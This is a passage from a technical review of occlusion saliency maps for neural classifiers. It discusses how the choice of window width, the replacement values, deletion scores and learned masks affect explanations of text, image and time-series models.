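In another task, the network had to predict from the preceding words whether a verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", although "editor" is closer. An explanation counted as a hit only if its top word was the verb's subject. The table gives the hit rates for correct predictions on this task, and for all usable documents on the other two.

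| Network | Yelp: 1 / 3 / 7 words | Newsgroups: 1 / 3 / 7 words | Verb agreement: 1 / 3 / 7 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.71 / 0.63 |
| GRU | 0.80 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.64 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 0.84 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.65 |
| Quasi-GRU | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.65 |
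| Convolutional | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.84 | not tested |

The quasi-recurrent networks combine words by convolution and then apply a simpler recurrent step. For verb agreement, Poerner and colleagues trained separate, smaller networks that read only forwards.

Wider windows improved the LSTM's scores on reviews but lowered them on verb agreement. The raw scores understate the gain on reviews because a randomly chosen word already scores 0.70. The single-word window achieved 13% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the wider windows achieved 77%. On verb agreement, the seven-word window did slightly worse than always choosing the last word before the verb, which scores 0.66.

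These results are consistent with how many words carry the evidence in each task. A review's sentiment can be spread over several neighbouring words, such as "highly recommend going here", while the number of a verb depends mainly on one noun. At width 7, smearing gives the word next to an isolated subject 86% of the subject's importance, so a small contribution from elsewhere can move the peak off the subject. The neighbour gets 67% at width 3 and none at width 1.

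However, the two tests also differ in how precisely they check the location. The review test counts a peak as a hit anywhere in the right sentence, even several words from the decisive word, while the verb test counts a peak one word off as a miss. The review test therefore hardly penalises smearing, so wide windows would look better there even if the evidence in both tasks had the same extent. Separating the effect of evidence length from that of the location check would require equally strict checks for short and long evidence.

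Wider windows lowered scores on verb agreement for all four networks, but raised scores on mixed documents for only some of them. On newsgroup posts, width made no difference to the GRU's score, and wider windows lowered the quasi-GRU's. On reviews, the quasi-GRU scored lower with a three-word window than with one or seven words, and its three-word score was below the 0.67 it gets from choosing a random word. The convolutional network scored below its random baseline of 0.66 at widths 1 and 3.

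Poerner and colleagues call occlusion inconsistent on mixed documents and point to a problem that Shrikumar and colleagues described, in which there are more relevant inputs than one window covers. This fits the LSTM's gain from wider windows, but it doesn't explain why a three-word window should be worse than a one-word window.

The class score may be part of the problem on reviews. With two classes, a network can respond to a positive word by lowering the "negative" score, which a map of the "positive" score would miss. Poerner and colleagues suspect this effect in two other methods that explain class scores. A wider window would not help, because the evidence would be in the other class's score.

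They also tested a variant that deletes the words instead of replacing them with zeros. For the LSTM it gave 0.85, 0.89 and 0.91 on reviews and 0.79, 0.73 and 0.66 on verb agreement. Both trends have the same direction as with zeros but are weaker. On verb agreement, the other three networks did worst with three deleted words and slightly better with seven. Deleting one word was less accurate than replacing it, perhaps because a missing word disturbs the grammar more than an empty placeholder does.

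Human annotators had marked the relevant words in a smaller set of newsgroup posts. As the window widened, the LSTM's hit rate on these posts rose from 0.19 to 0.32 and 0.43, the GRU's stayed between 0.74 and 0.77, and the quasi-GRU's fell from 0.49 to 0.37 and 0.35. The best width therefore depended on the network as well as the task. However, this benchmark measures agreement with people and covers at most 150 correctly classified posts per network.

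All these tests use only the word that the map ranks as most important, so a map that highlights one phrase and a map that highlights half the document both count as hits if their peaks fall in the right place. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and the subject is not always the only clue to the verb. In "few if any events in history are", for example, the word "few" is a reasonable sign of the plural. They advise caution about the absolute hit rates but consider comparisons between methods valid. Comparisons between widths are less reliable, because the tolerance of the test favours some widths over others.

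### Random masks and longer segments

RISE's random masks give coarse maps when their cells are large and noisy maps when the cells are small. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, puts the limits at about six and 12 cells per side, or cells about 37 and 19 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image.

With smaller cells, a random mask is less likely to leave a whole feature visible. If each cell stays visible with probability one half, a feature that fills four cells is fully visible in 6% of masks. If the cells are half as wide, the same feature fills 16 cells and is fully visible in 0.0015% of masks. This makes the saliency estimates noisier, but using more masks can reduce the noise.

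Sakowicz notes that small cells tend to give more precise maps than large ones when an image contains several objects of the same class. Replacing square cells with irregular polygons modestly improved the insertion and deletion results throughout, but it helped locate objects only when the cells were large.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a time series into segments, then estimates a Shapley value for each segment. The experiments cover five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of drawing boundaries did, and segments of equal length beat most of the elaborate alternatives.

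When segments are equal, choosing their number also sets their width. With ten segments, each would be 15 steps long in the study's 150-step gesture recordings and about 477 steps long in its 4,767-step measurements of star brightness. The result therefore suggests that users should spend more effort on choosing the width than on finding natural boundaries. However, the choice of segments or background did seem to matter in some cases, including for a residual network on the star data.

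This is only indirect evidence about occlusion, because Shapley values give redundant evidence some credit even in short segments. More segments also mean more combinations to sample, so noisier estimates may explain some of the effect of the number of segments.

The 2025 study also found that dividing a segment's value by its length improved the scores in most cases. Without the division, every step in a 100-step segment with a value of 0.5 would rank above every step in a 5-step segment with a value of 0.4, even though the long segment contributes 0.005 per step and the short one 0.08. Dividing by the width doesn't change the ranking for occlusion with one fixed width, but it matters when a user compares drops from windows of different widths, since a wide window can produce a larger drop because it hides more.

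*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports an advantage for placing segment boundaries where the distribution of values changes, subject to a minimum segment length. On artificial series with known patterns, its explanations overlapped with the true pattern 24.4% better than those of the strongest competitor. Some of the competing methods use fixed windows. But *GroupSegment-SHAP* also groups related sensor channels, which most of its competitors do not, so the gain may come from the grouping rather than the segment boundaries.

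## Choosing a width without a ground truth

The best width in these experiments changed with the task, the size of the object and even the network, so no width can simply be copied to a new classifier. A user has to choose one without knowing which inputs the classifier uses. Every available method has a weakness, though some are easier to manage than others.

### Choosing by eye

The usual approach is to make maps at several widths and keep the one that looks best. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby did this and settled on 5 steps for digits and 25 for heartbeats. They explain that they wanted their later measurements to reflect how useful the maps were to a reader. That's a sensible aim, since an accurate map is of little use if nobody can read it.

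People already have an idea of what the map should look like, which can mislead them when they choose a width. As Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024) point out in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, domain experts expect certain features to influence the classification. A cardiologist will expect a heartbeat map to highlight the QRS complex, which is the tall spike and the small dips on either side of it. A width that gives one smooth band over the complex will look right, even if the network uses only the steep edge of the spike.

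This also weakens any later check by an expert. With seven widths and three replacement values, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had 21 combinations to choose from. If each had an independent one in ten chance of looking plausible by accident, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.9^{21}$, or 89%. The real chance is lower because neighbouring widths give similar maps. They also used one width for all heartbeats instead of tuning it to individual maps, and found that the salient regions were consistent within each class. But a width that makes every map look too neat would also pass that consistency test.

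Sarpong and Commey describe a sanity check that replaces the network's weights with random numbers, after which the saliency map should change substantially. The person choosing the width could do this check blind, comparing maps from the trained and randomised networks without knowing which is which. If both look equally convincing at some width, the map's appearance is no reason to choose that width.

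### The known length of an event

A user who knows how long the events in a signal last can use that to set the window width. Recordings in the MIT-BIH database have 360 samples per second, so a window of 25 steps hides 69 milliseconds. A normal QRS complex lasts about 80 to 100 milliseconds, or 29 to 36 steps, so the window is slightly too short to hide all of it. In complete right bundle branch block, the complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds, or 43 steps, and the window covers little more than half of it. A pacemaker's spike is much shorter than the window.

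A width that suits one class may not suit another. *XEM* (2020) describes the same problem in a method that classifies time series using windows of one fixed length. In its synthetic example, recognising one class requires a window covering 80% of the series, while 20% is enough for another. The method uses 80% for both, so its explanations for the second class include stretches that don't distinguish it. With occlusion, a user can avoid this by choosing a separate width for each class.

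Converting milliseconds to steps also requires every step to have the same duration. In the ECG5000 dataset that Mozolewski and colleagues used, every heartbeat was interpolated to 140 steps, so ten steps can last longer in one heartbeat than in another.

When a signal has no familiar events, software can estimate a typical length from the data. *ClaSP* (2022), a method for dividing long recordings into segments, learns its window size this way because finding an expert to set it is slow and costly. *CLaP* (2025), which also identifies recurring states in a recording, tested four estimation methods, including the dominant Fourier frequency and the time shift at which the signal best matches itself, and the choice made almost no difference to its results. Occlusion may be far more sensitive to the choice of method. For example, if a slow wave with a period of 100 steps dominates the signal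 but the classifier responds to a 5-step spike on top of it, the Fourier method will give a window 20 times too wide.

### A stated compromise

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* explicitly justifies its window width. The study trained a network to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls, using EEG recordings from 140 participants. Each input has 19 channels of 400 samples, at 200 samples per second. The 50-sample window therefore hides a quarter of a second, or an eighth of the segment, and the stride of 25 samples makes neighbouring windows overlap by half.

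The study describes this width as a compromise, because a much larger window may obscure local patterns and a much smaller one may not disturb distributed features enough. Both concerns are justified, but they would support a width of 25 or 100 just as well. The study reports no results for other widths.

The window also affects slow and fast brain waves differently. It hides two and a half cycles of a 10 Hz alpha wave but only half a cycle of a 2 Hz delta wave, so most of the delta wave remains visible on either side. DeepSHAP, another explanation method in the study, gave slow waves in the frontal regions more importance for the depressed group. Occlusion at this width could easily underestimate the contribution of these slow waves.

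Redundancy between channels is harder to deal with, because each window hides only one channel and neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. If the network can get the same evidence from the next electrode, even a window 400 samples wide may produce almost no drop. The user would need to hide several channels at once.

The study found its importance values over time unstable and hard to interpret, so it reports its main results per channel. Those results can't show whether a 50-sample window was a good choice for locating evidence in time.

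### Using a deletion score

A number might seem more objective than the user's eye. The deletion score of van der Westhuizen and Lasenby hides all inputs whose scaled importance exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ and measures the fall in the class score. Hiding the entire input could produce the largest fall, so they multiply the result by the share of the input that remains visible:

$$\text{deletion score} = (s_0 - s_M)\,\frac{T-M}{T}$$

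Here $s_0$ is the class score on the intact input, $s_M$ is the score with the $M$ highest-ranked inputs hidden, and $T$ is the length of the sequence. In this version, a higher value is better.

For the toy classifier, take all steps with at least half the peak importance:

| Width | Steps hidden | Fall in class score | Share still visible | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9–12 | 1/3 | 16/20 | 0.27 |
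| 6 | 8–13 | 1 | 14/20 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 7–14 | 1 | 12/20 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 5–16 | 1 | 8/20 | 0.40 |

The deletion score is highest at width 6, where the marked region matches the evidence exactly. No other set of steps could score higher than 0.70, so the score seems to solve the problem.

But this result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Width 4 | Width 6 | Width 8 | Width 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
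| 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | **0.70** |

All three thresholds can produce the ideal score, but each at a different width. A wide window produces a broad peak of importance, and a high threshold keeps only the six evidence steps. A narrow window needs a low threshold to include all six. A user who fixes the threshold at 0.85 would therefore choose width 12, even though the map at that width gives some importance to all 20 steps.

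Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 0.32, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.33 for the four widths. This rules out 4 and 12 but hardly separates 6 from 8. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also reported results over a range of thresholds, but they chose the widths by eye and then used the score to compare occlusion with other methods. They did not propose using it to set the width.

The penalty for marking too much also shrinks as sequences get longer. If the toy sequence had 180 extra steps without evidence, the deletion score at a threshold of 0.5 would be 0.97 for width 6 and 0.94 for width 12. A user would have little reason to prefer the narrower window, although the wider one still marks twice as many steps as the classifier uses.

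### Scoring hiding by more hiding

The deletion score is also partly circular. An occlusion map marks steps where a replacement value lowers the class score, and the deletion test then replaces those steps and checks whether the score falls. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used zero as the replacement value in both. If a network responds badly to a flat line in place of a spike, the map will mark the spike and the deletion test will appear to confirm it, even if the network did not need the spike's shape.

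The test is only partly circular, because the set of steps it hides differs from the set hidden by any single window. On the toy classifier, at width 4 and a threshold of 0.85, it hides only steps 10 and 11, and the class score does not fall. The test can therefore reveal that a map has marked too few steps, but if it also replaces hidden steps with zeros, it will miss cases where the classifier handles zeros badly.

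Using another replacement value for the test would help, but it can change which map scores best. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared seven explanation methods using 16 ways of replacing the marked values. On FordA, a dataset of sensor readings, a simple gradient method did best when they replaced whole stretches with unusually low values, which changed 2,088 of 3,601 predictions. Occlusion did best when they used zeros. The ranking of two window widths could change in the same way.

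Schlegel and Keim recommend using several replacement strategies and combining the results, but some strategies are clearly too disruptive. On a dataset of household electrical devices, replacing marked values with the dataset's maximum changed 8,906 of 8,926 predictions for one method. They kept replacing values until the prediction changed or about three quarters of the series had been replaced, so this result may be due more to the extreme value than to the accuracy of the map. Their strategies for replacing stretches also use a fixed length of 10% of the series, so the test itself involves a choice of window width.

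Mozolewski and colleagues instead move the values towards a typical heartbeat of the same or the opposite class. They found that this separated explanation methods more clearly. But the method that clearly scores best is not necessarily the most faithful, so this doesn't settle which replacement to use.

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar gaps. In a test called ROAR, which Sarpong and Commey describe, the user hides the inputs a map ranks as most important throughout the dataset, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy drops. This takes a lot of computing, especially with seven widths to compare. The result can also mislead when evidence is redundant. If a map marks only steps 9 to 12 of the toy sequence, a new network could learn to classify from steps 8 and 13 alone with no drop in accuracy, even though the original classifier used the hidden steps.

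### When the score works for only one class

An average score can also hide large differences between classes. Baer and colleagues tested this with two networks, four datasets and five explanation methods, including occlusion. They used 300 test series per class and hid up to half of each series in steps of 2%, once starting with the most important values and once with the least important. Their degradation score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders. It ranges from −1 to 1 and should be clearly positive for a good map.

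They then subtracted half of the difference between the two classes' average scores. If the classes have equal numbers of series, the result is simply the lower of the two averages:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a,b)$$

This makes it possible to work out roughly how each class did. The table shows the results for occlusion maps of the network InceptionTime, with zeros as the replacement in the test:

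| Dataset | Average score | Lower-scoring class | Higher-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 |

In each of the three datasets, almost all of the score came from one class. For the other class, hiding the most important values had about the same effect as hiding the least important ones. The fourth dataset, which has seven classes, showed a smaller reduction, from 0.269 to 0.162, but Baer and colleagues caution that averaging over many pairs of classes may understate the effect.

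They suggest that a network may associate the replacement value with one of the classes, in which case zeros would support that class instead of removing evidence for it. The choice of replacement had a large effect, since the same Wafer maps scored 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with random noise.

A correct map can still score low. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their FordB network learned to recognise one class and assigned everything else to the other. For such a network, the evidence for the second class is the absence of the first class's features. Hiding parts of the signal doesn't remove that absence, so the drop may be close to zero at every width.

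The average deletion score therefore mostly reflects the class that responds to the test. In a medical dataset, that might be the common, healthy class or the rare, pathological one. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class, and a user can also choose a width for each class without extra computation. If the score for one class is flat at all widths, it can't be used to choose a width for that class.

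### Agreement between neighbouring widths

Another approach is to look for widths where a small change in width barely alters the map. If the map changes completely between widths of 10 and 11 steps, its details are unreliable. But agreement between neighbouring widths is weak evidence that either map is right.

The toy classifier gives the same blank map at widths 1, 2 and 3, so the maps agree perfectly but miss all of the evidence. Maps from wide windows can also agree on the wrong steps. In the variant with two separate groups of evidence, the misleading plateau covers the same steps at every width from 14 to 20.

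Comparing maps at consecutive widths also favours wide windows. With one important step and additive evidence, the map marks $2w-1$ steps, so the region marked at width 2 covers 60% of the region at width 3, while the region at width 25 covers 96% of the region at width 26. The wider maps are more alike only because adding one step to a wide window changes it proportionally less. Comparing each width with its double is fairer, and gives an overlap of 43% between widths 2 and 4 and 49% between widths 25 and 50.

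Other kinds of agreement between explanations have the same limitation. Of the five methods in the EEG study, occlusion had the highest agreement between channel rankings, at 0.428 compared with 0.303 to 0.355 for the others. This consistency is encouraging, but a window that always missed the slow waves could be equally consistent.

### Planted evidence

The user can create a ground truth by planting a feature in the data, such as a short bump at a random position in the heartbeats of one class. After training a classifier on the data and checking that it fails when the bump is missing, the user knows where the evidence is and can see which width recovers it best. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text, in which researchers insert words that reveal the class and confirm that the network relies on them.

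*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, 2025) compares two ways of evaluating a saliency map, using artificial series with features planted at known times. The first, a deletion score, measures how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked values are removed. The second measures how well the map overlaps with the planted feature. The two should agree if the deletion score is a good substitute for a ground truth. A user could run this comparison before relying on a deletion score to choose a width.

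A width chosen using a planted feature may not work on real data, since the network may combine real evidence differently. Suppose the user plants six steps that each add one sixth to the class score. Widths 1 to 5 all mark exactly these six steps at half the peak, so the user might reasonably choose width 1 for the sharpest map. But width 1 gives a blank map on the toy classifier, which also has six evidence steps, because those steps are redundant, unlike the planted ones.

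The user could test how much this matters by planting bumps of different lengths, with one, two or three copies per series. If the same width worked in all cases, it would be a safer choice for the real data. More likely, the best width will vary, and the results will show which kinds of evidence a given width would miss.

The user can also keep the original network, paste a stretch from a paced heartbeat into the same position in a normal one, and check whether the score for "paced" rises. If it does, the pasted stretch must be responsible, possibly in combination with its surroundings, because nothing else has changed. A map of the difference between the edited and unedited heartbeats' drops should then point to that stretch. The joins can cause false signals, so the user also needs to paste in stretches from other normal heartbeats as a control.

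### A sweep with random windows

Without a ground truth, the most useful approach is to try a range of widths and record the actual size of the drops. Doubling the width each time covers a large range with few runs. For a heartbeat of 216 steps, widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 need 1,632 runs, the same number as the seven widths used by van der Westhuizen and Lasenby.

The largest drop at each width gives a clue about how the evidence works. The table compares three classifiers that use the same six steps:

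| Width | Any three steps are enough | Each step adds one sixth | All six are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the window widens, the drop in the classifier's score stays flat and then rises steeply if the evidence is redundant, rises steadily if it is additive, and reaches its full size immediately if it is jointly necessary. Scaling each map to the range 0 to 1 would remove these differences.

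In a trained network, the largest drop may keep growing simply because wider windows disturb the network more. Random windows of the same width provide a baseline. For the toy classifier, using only full-size windows, the comparison looks like this:

| Width | Largest drop | Average drop of a random window | Difference | Windows with an equally large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 3 of 17 |
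| 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 2 of 16 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 of 15 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 3 of 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 7 of 9 |

This comparison needs no importance threshold, and it shows the problem at width 12, where almost any window produces a large drop. In a much longer sequence, the difference would fall more slowly after width 6. The user should therefore choose the narrowest width at which the difference has nearly levelled off, rather than simply the highest value.

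The largest drop also needs a second measurement, because the largest of many values is partly due to chance. In the earlier example of a thin feature, a real step had an effect of 0.04 and a typical background change was 0.05. Among 200 background changes, the largest would typically be around 0.14, more than three times the effect of a real step. Measuring the same window again with another replacement value, and comparing it with random windows filled in the same way, makes chance less likely to determine the width.

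The complete procedure would be:

1. Make maps at widths that double each time, using class scores and a stride of 1.
2. Keep the unscaled drops and find the window with the largest drop at each width.
3. Hide that window again with a different replacement value, and do the same with random windows of equal width.
4. Repeat this over many inputs and look at the results for each class separately.
5. Choose the narrowest width at which the advantage over random windows has nearly levelled off, and show the maps at half and double that width beside it.

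This procedure can still choose too wide a window. For the additive classifier it also picks width 6, which marks eight steps, although width 1 would have marked exactly six. The procedure won't find evidence scattered across the sequence, and it can still give misleading results if the network reacts badly to both replacement values. But the user will at least see how large the effects are and how much the result depends on the width.

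### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, and they make clear that it is not an established standard. Most of the items translate easily to occlusion:

| Checklist topic | What to state for an occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The network, the class and whether the map uses class scores or probabilities |
| Features and display | Window width and shape, and any averaging, scaling or absolute values |
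| Reference and meaning of absence | The replacement value or the method for generating it |
| Sampling | The stride, the treatment of the edges and the number of runs |
| Sanity check | How the map changes when the network has random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | The comparison with random windows and the maps at neighbouring widths |
| Known failures | Signs of redundant evidence, smearing or a reaction to the gap itself |

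The remaining items cover the method's mathematical guarantees and the accuracy of any approximation. For occlusion, the study should state that the importance values do not necessarily add up to the class score.

The checklist covers the settings but does not require a comparison of widths. The EEG study, for example, reports its window size, stride, replacement value, output and method of combining results. A reader could closely reproduce its occlusion analysis from these details, but could not tell whether a 25-sample window would have ranked the channels differently. Studies should therefore also report the largest unscaled drop at every width they tried, including the widths they rejected.

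Schlegel and Keim suggest summarizing each test on a one-page card that lists how many predictions changed, which classes they changed between, how many values the test had to replace and how far the altered series moved from the original. Making a separate card for each width would show whether widening the window revealed more evidence or merely made the signal less realistic.

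## Methods that do not fix one width

A sweep over widths still hides one unbroken stretch per run, so it can't hide two distant cues without hiding everything between them. Other methods replace the fixed window by searching for a mask with gradient descent, averaging over many random masks, or fitting the window to the signal. Each of these methods has another setting that partly replaces the width.

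### A mask learned by gradient descent

A learned mask gives every input a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the input unchanged and 0 replaces it completely. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the idea for images in two versions. The deletion version searches for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score, and the preservation version for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high.

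Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby adapted the deletion version to LSTMs. Each input becomes $m_t x_t + (1-m_t)k$, where $m_t$ is the mask value and $k$ the replacement value. The best mask is the one that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1-m_t) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |m_{t+1}-m_t| \;+\; s_c(\text{masked input}).$$

The first term penalises the amount hidden. Without it, hiding the whole sequence would often be the best solution. The second penalises changes in the mask between neighbouring steps, which favours a few solid blocks over many scattered points. The third is the class score after masking. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two penalties relative to a fall in the score.

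The smoothness penalty is included because a search that only minimizes the score can exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture.

This objective does not require the masked steps to form a single block. If the toy classifier's evidence is at steps 3–5 and 16–18, a mask can hide those six steps and leave the ten between them visible, which no sliding window can do.

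Whether the search finds that mask depends on where it starts. Suppose a half-hidden step of the toy counts as half a step of evidence. On the intact input, hiding a little of any step leaves the score at 1, so the gradient of the score is zero and the first penalty keeps every mask value at 1. If the search starts with everything hidden and $\lambda_2 = 0$, it uncovers the 14 empty steps and keeps the six evidence steps hidden for any $\lambda_1$ below 1/3. Fong and Vedaldi avoid starting at a zero gradient by using a centred disc just large enough to remove 99% of the score. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried starting values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and got clearly the best results with 1, so the gradient of their LSTMs' scores was probably not zero at the intact input.

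They ran 500 iterations of Adam, a form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam usually moves each value by no more than about the learning rate per iteration, so 500 iterations could lower a mask value from 1 to only about 0.5. If they optimised the mask values directly, they never tested a complete deletion. Scaling the finished mask to 0–1 would hide this, because the lowest value always becomes 0. In the toy example, halving all six evidence steps leaves three steps' worth of evidence, which still gives the full score.

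### What the mask's victory is worth

The learned mask reduced the class score most on both the digits and the heartbeats. Even when van der Westhuizen and Lasenby hid only the inputs above 0.9 on the scaled map, the score fell a lot.

The comparison favours the mask, though, because the mask is optimised for almost exactly the quantity that the test measures. The search minimises the class score under zero replacement, with a penalty on the amount hidden, and the deletion score measures the fall in that same class score, with a discount for the amount hidden. The occlusion maps, by contrast, used a width chosen by eye.

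The maps are more informative about width. On paced heartbeats, the mask marked the narrow upstroke of the pacing spike, while occlusion with a 25-step window marked the transition from the R-peak to the S-wave. A window that wide could easily have blurred such a short spike into its surroundings. In right bundle branch block, the mask also marked the extra bump before the R-peak. A cardiologist would look for both features, but nobody checked whether a 5-step window would have found them too.

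### Size was the question

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby write that the method is insensitive to the penalty weights. In their experience, different weights change the size of the marked regions but not which features are marked. That change in size matters to someone choosing a window width, because the width also controls the size of the marked region.

The second half of the claim doesn't hold in general either. Take an additive classifier in which a block of $L$ neighbouring steps contributes $a$ per step. Hiding the block lowers the score by $La$, costs $L\lambda_1$ for the amount hidden and costs $2\lambda_2$ for its two edges. The mask therefore marks the block only if

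$$L(a-\lambda_1) > 2\lambda_2 .$$

Suppose such a classifier uses a one-step spike that contributes 0.3 and a 25-step wave that contributes 0.04 per step, 100 steps apart. The penalty weights decide which of them appears:

| | $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ | $\lambda_1 = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ | spike and wave | spike only |
| $\lambda_2 = 0.2$ | wave only | neither |

Raising the first weight removes thin features, even long ones, and raising the second removes short features, even strong ones. Fong and Vedaldi saw a similar effect in photographs, where very small objects produced no clear mask, and they attribute it to the two penalties.

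The weights can also merge features. Filling a gap of $g$ steps between two hidden blocks costs $g\lambda_1$ but saves two edges, so the mask covers the gap whenever

$$g < \frac{2\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}.$$

The ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ acts much like a window width. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ on all their data. With that value, $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ would fill gaps of up to 19 empty steps, while $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ would fill only single steps. Unlike the effect of a width, the effect of the weights depends on the scale of the class score, so the same pair can behave differently on another network.

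Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, measured the effect of such a weight on artificial data. Each series has 200 steps and three channels, and at every step exactly one channel determines the label. The explained network is a GRU. His mask keeps inputs instead of deleting them, and his second penalty concerns the replacement values, not smoothness. Precision is the share of marked inputs that matter, and recall is the share of important inputs that the mask marks, both averaged over thresholds:

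| Weight on the size of the mask | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 mostly removes irrelevant inputs from the mask, which fits the claim about LSTMs. At 10, the mask loses most of the real features. A user without a ground truth would see the marked region shrink in both cases, but could not tell whether it had lost irrelevant inputs or real features.

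The mask's size also depends on whether the input is shifted at random during the search. Fong and Vedaldi shift the image by up to three pixels so that the mask can't rely on exact positions. A one-pixel feature would then need a mask four pixels wide in each direction. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried such shifts but left them out because the masks became larger than necessary.

### Fixing the area instead of the penalty

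Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that the terms of the original objective have no common unit. Weighting the terms differently gives different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the share of the image that stays visible and look for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score. They repeat this for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and report the smallest area that still reaches the intact image's score.

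An area is much easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and the sweep shows how the score grows as more of the image appears. But the smallest sufficient area can leave out some of the evidence the classifier uses. On the toy classifier, this area is three of the 20 steps. Any three of the six evidence steps are enough, so there are 20 equally good choices, and each omits half of the evidence. When evidence is redundant, a deletion mask is better for finding all of it.

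Fong and colleagues write that their approach removes all tunable settings from the optimisation problem, but some settings remain outside it. A smoothing kernel limits how quickly the mask can change, which sets the finest detail it can show. For a test that needed a single highest point, they added the masks for four areas and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side. On a 224-pixel image, that blur alone turns one marked pixel into a spot about 47 pixels wide at half its peak value.

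### Dynamask and learned replacements

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, extended the area constraint to time series. Their method, Dynamask, keeps a chosen fraction of the inputs and searches for the smallest fraction that reproduces the prediction closely enough. It can also penalise jumps in the mask over time.

Dynamask replaces a hidden value with a moving average or a blur of the values around it, so it still depends on a width. A moving average over five steps on either side keeps 98% of the amplitude of a wave with a period of 100 steps. If the classifier relies on that wave, hiding every step this way barely changes the prediction.

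In their first experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a formula instead of a network, so they knew which inputs mattered. At certain times, the formula's output was the sum of the squares of certain inputs. Dynamask's recall was 0.58 when few channels mattered and 0.68 when few time steps mattered. Occlusion's recall was 0.14 in both cases, with a precision of 1.00.

Much of occlusion's shortfall in these figures comes from the measure used. Crabbé and van der Schaar scored one input at a time, which is a window of width 1. That width is ideal for a sum of squares, because replacing an input with zero lowers the sum by exactly that input's contribution. Recall averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1 equals the mean scaled importance of the inputs that matter. Among 100 independent normal values, the largest square is typically about seven times the average one, so even a perfect map of the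 contributions would score around 0.14. Masks score higher when they give every relevant input a value near 1, whether or not the inputs contribute equally.

The second experiment was the three-channel task that Enguehard later reused. There the published order changed when he ran the comparison again, with corrections to what he describes as issues in the original implementation:

| | Precision in 2021 | Recall in 2021 | Precision in 2023 | Recall in 2023 |
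|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

Occlusion went from clearly less precise than Dynamask to clearly more precise. Its recall stayed low, which again may partly reflect graded importance values.

Enguehard argues that a fixed blur or average is a poor replacement for signals with long patterns. If a signal has regular spikes and only an unusually tall one matters, flattening a regular spike creates an anomaly that may change the output. He therefore trains a small network to produce the replacement values together with the mask. The network could replace the regular spike with another regular spike, and the output would stay the same.

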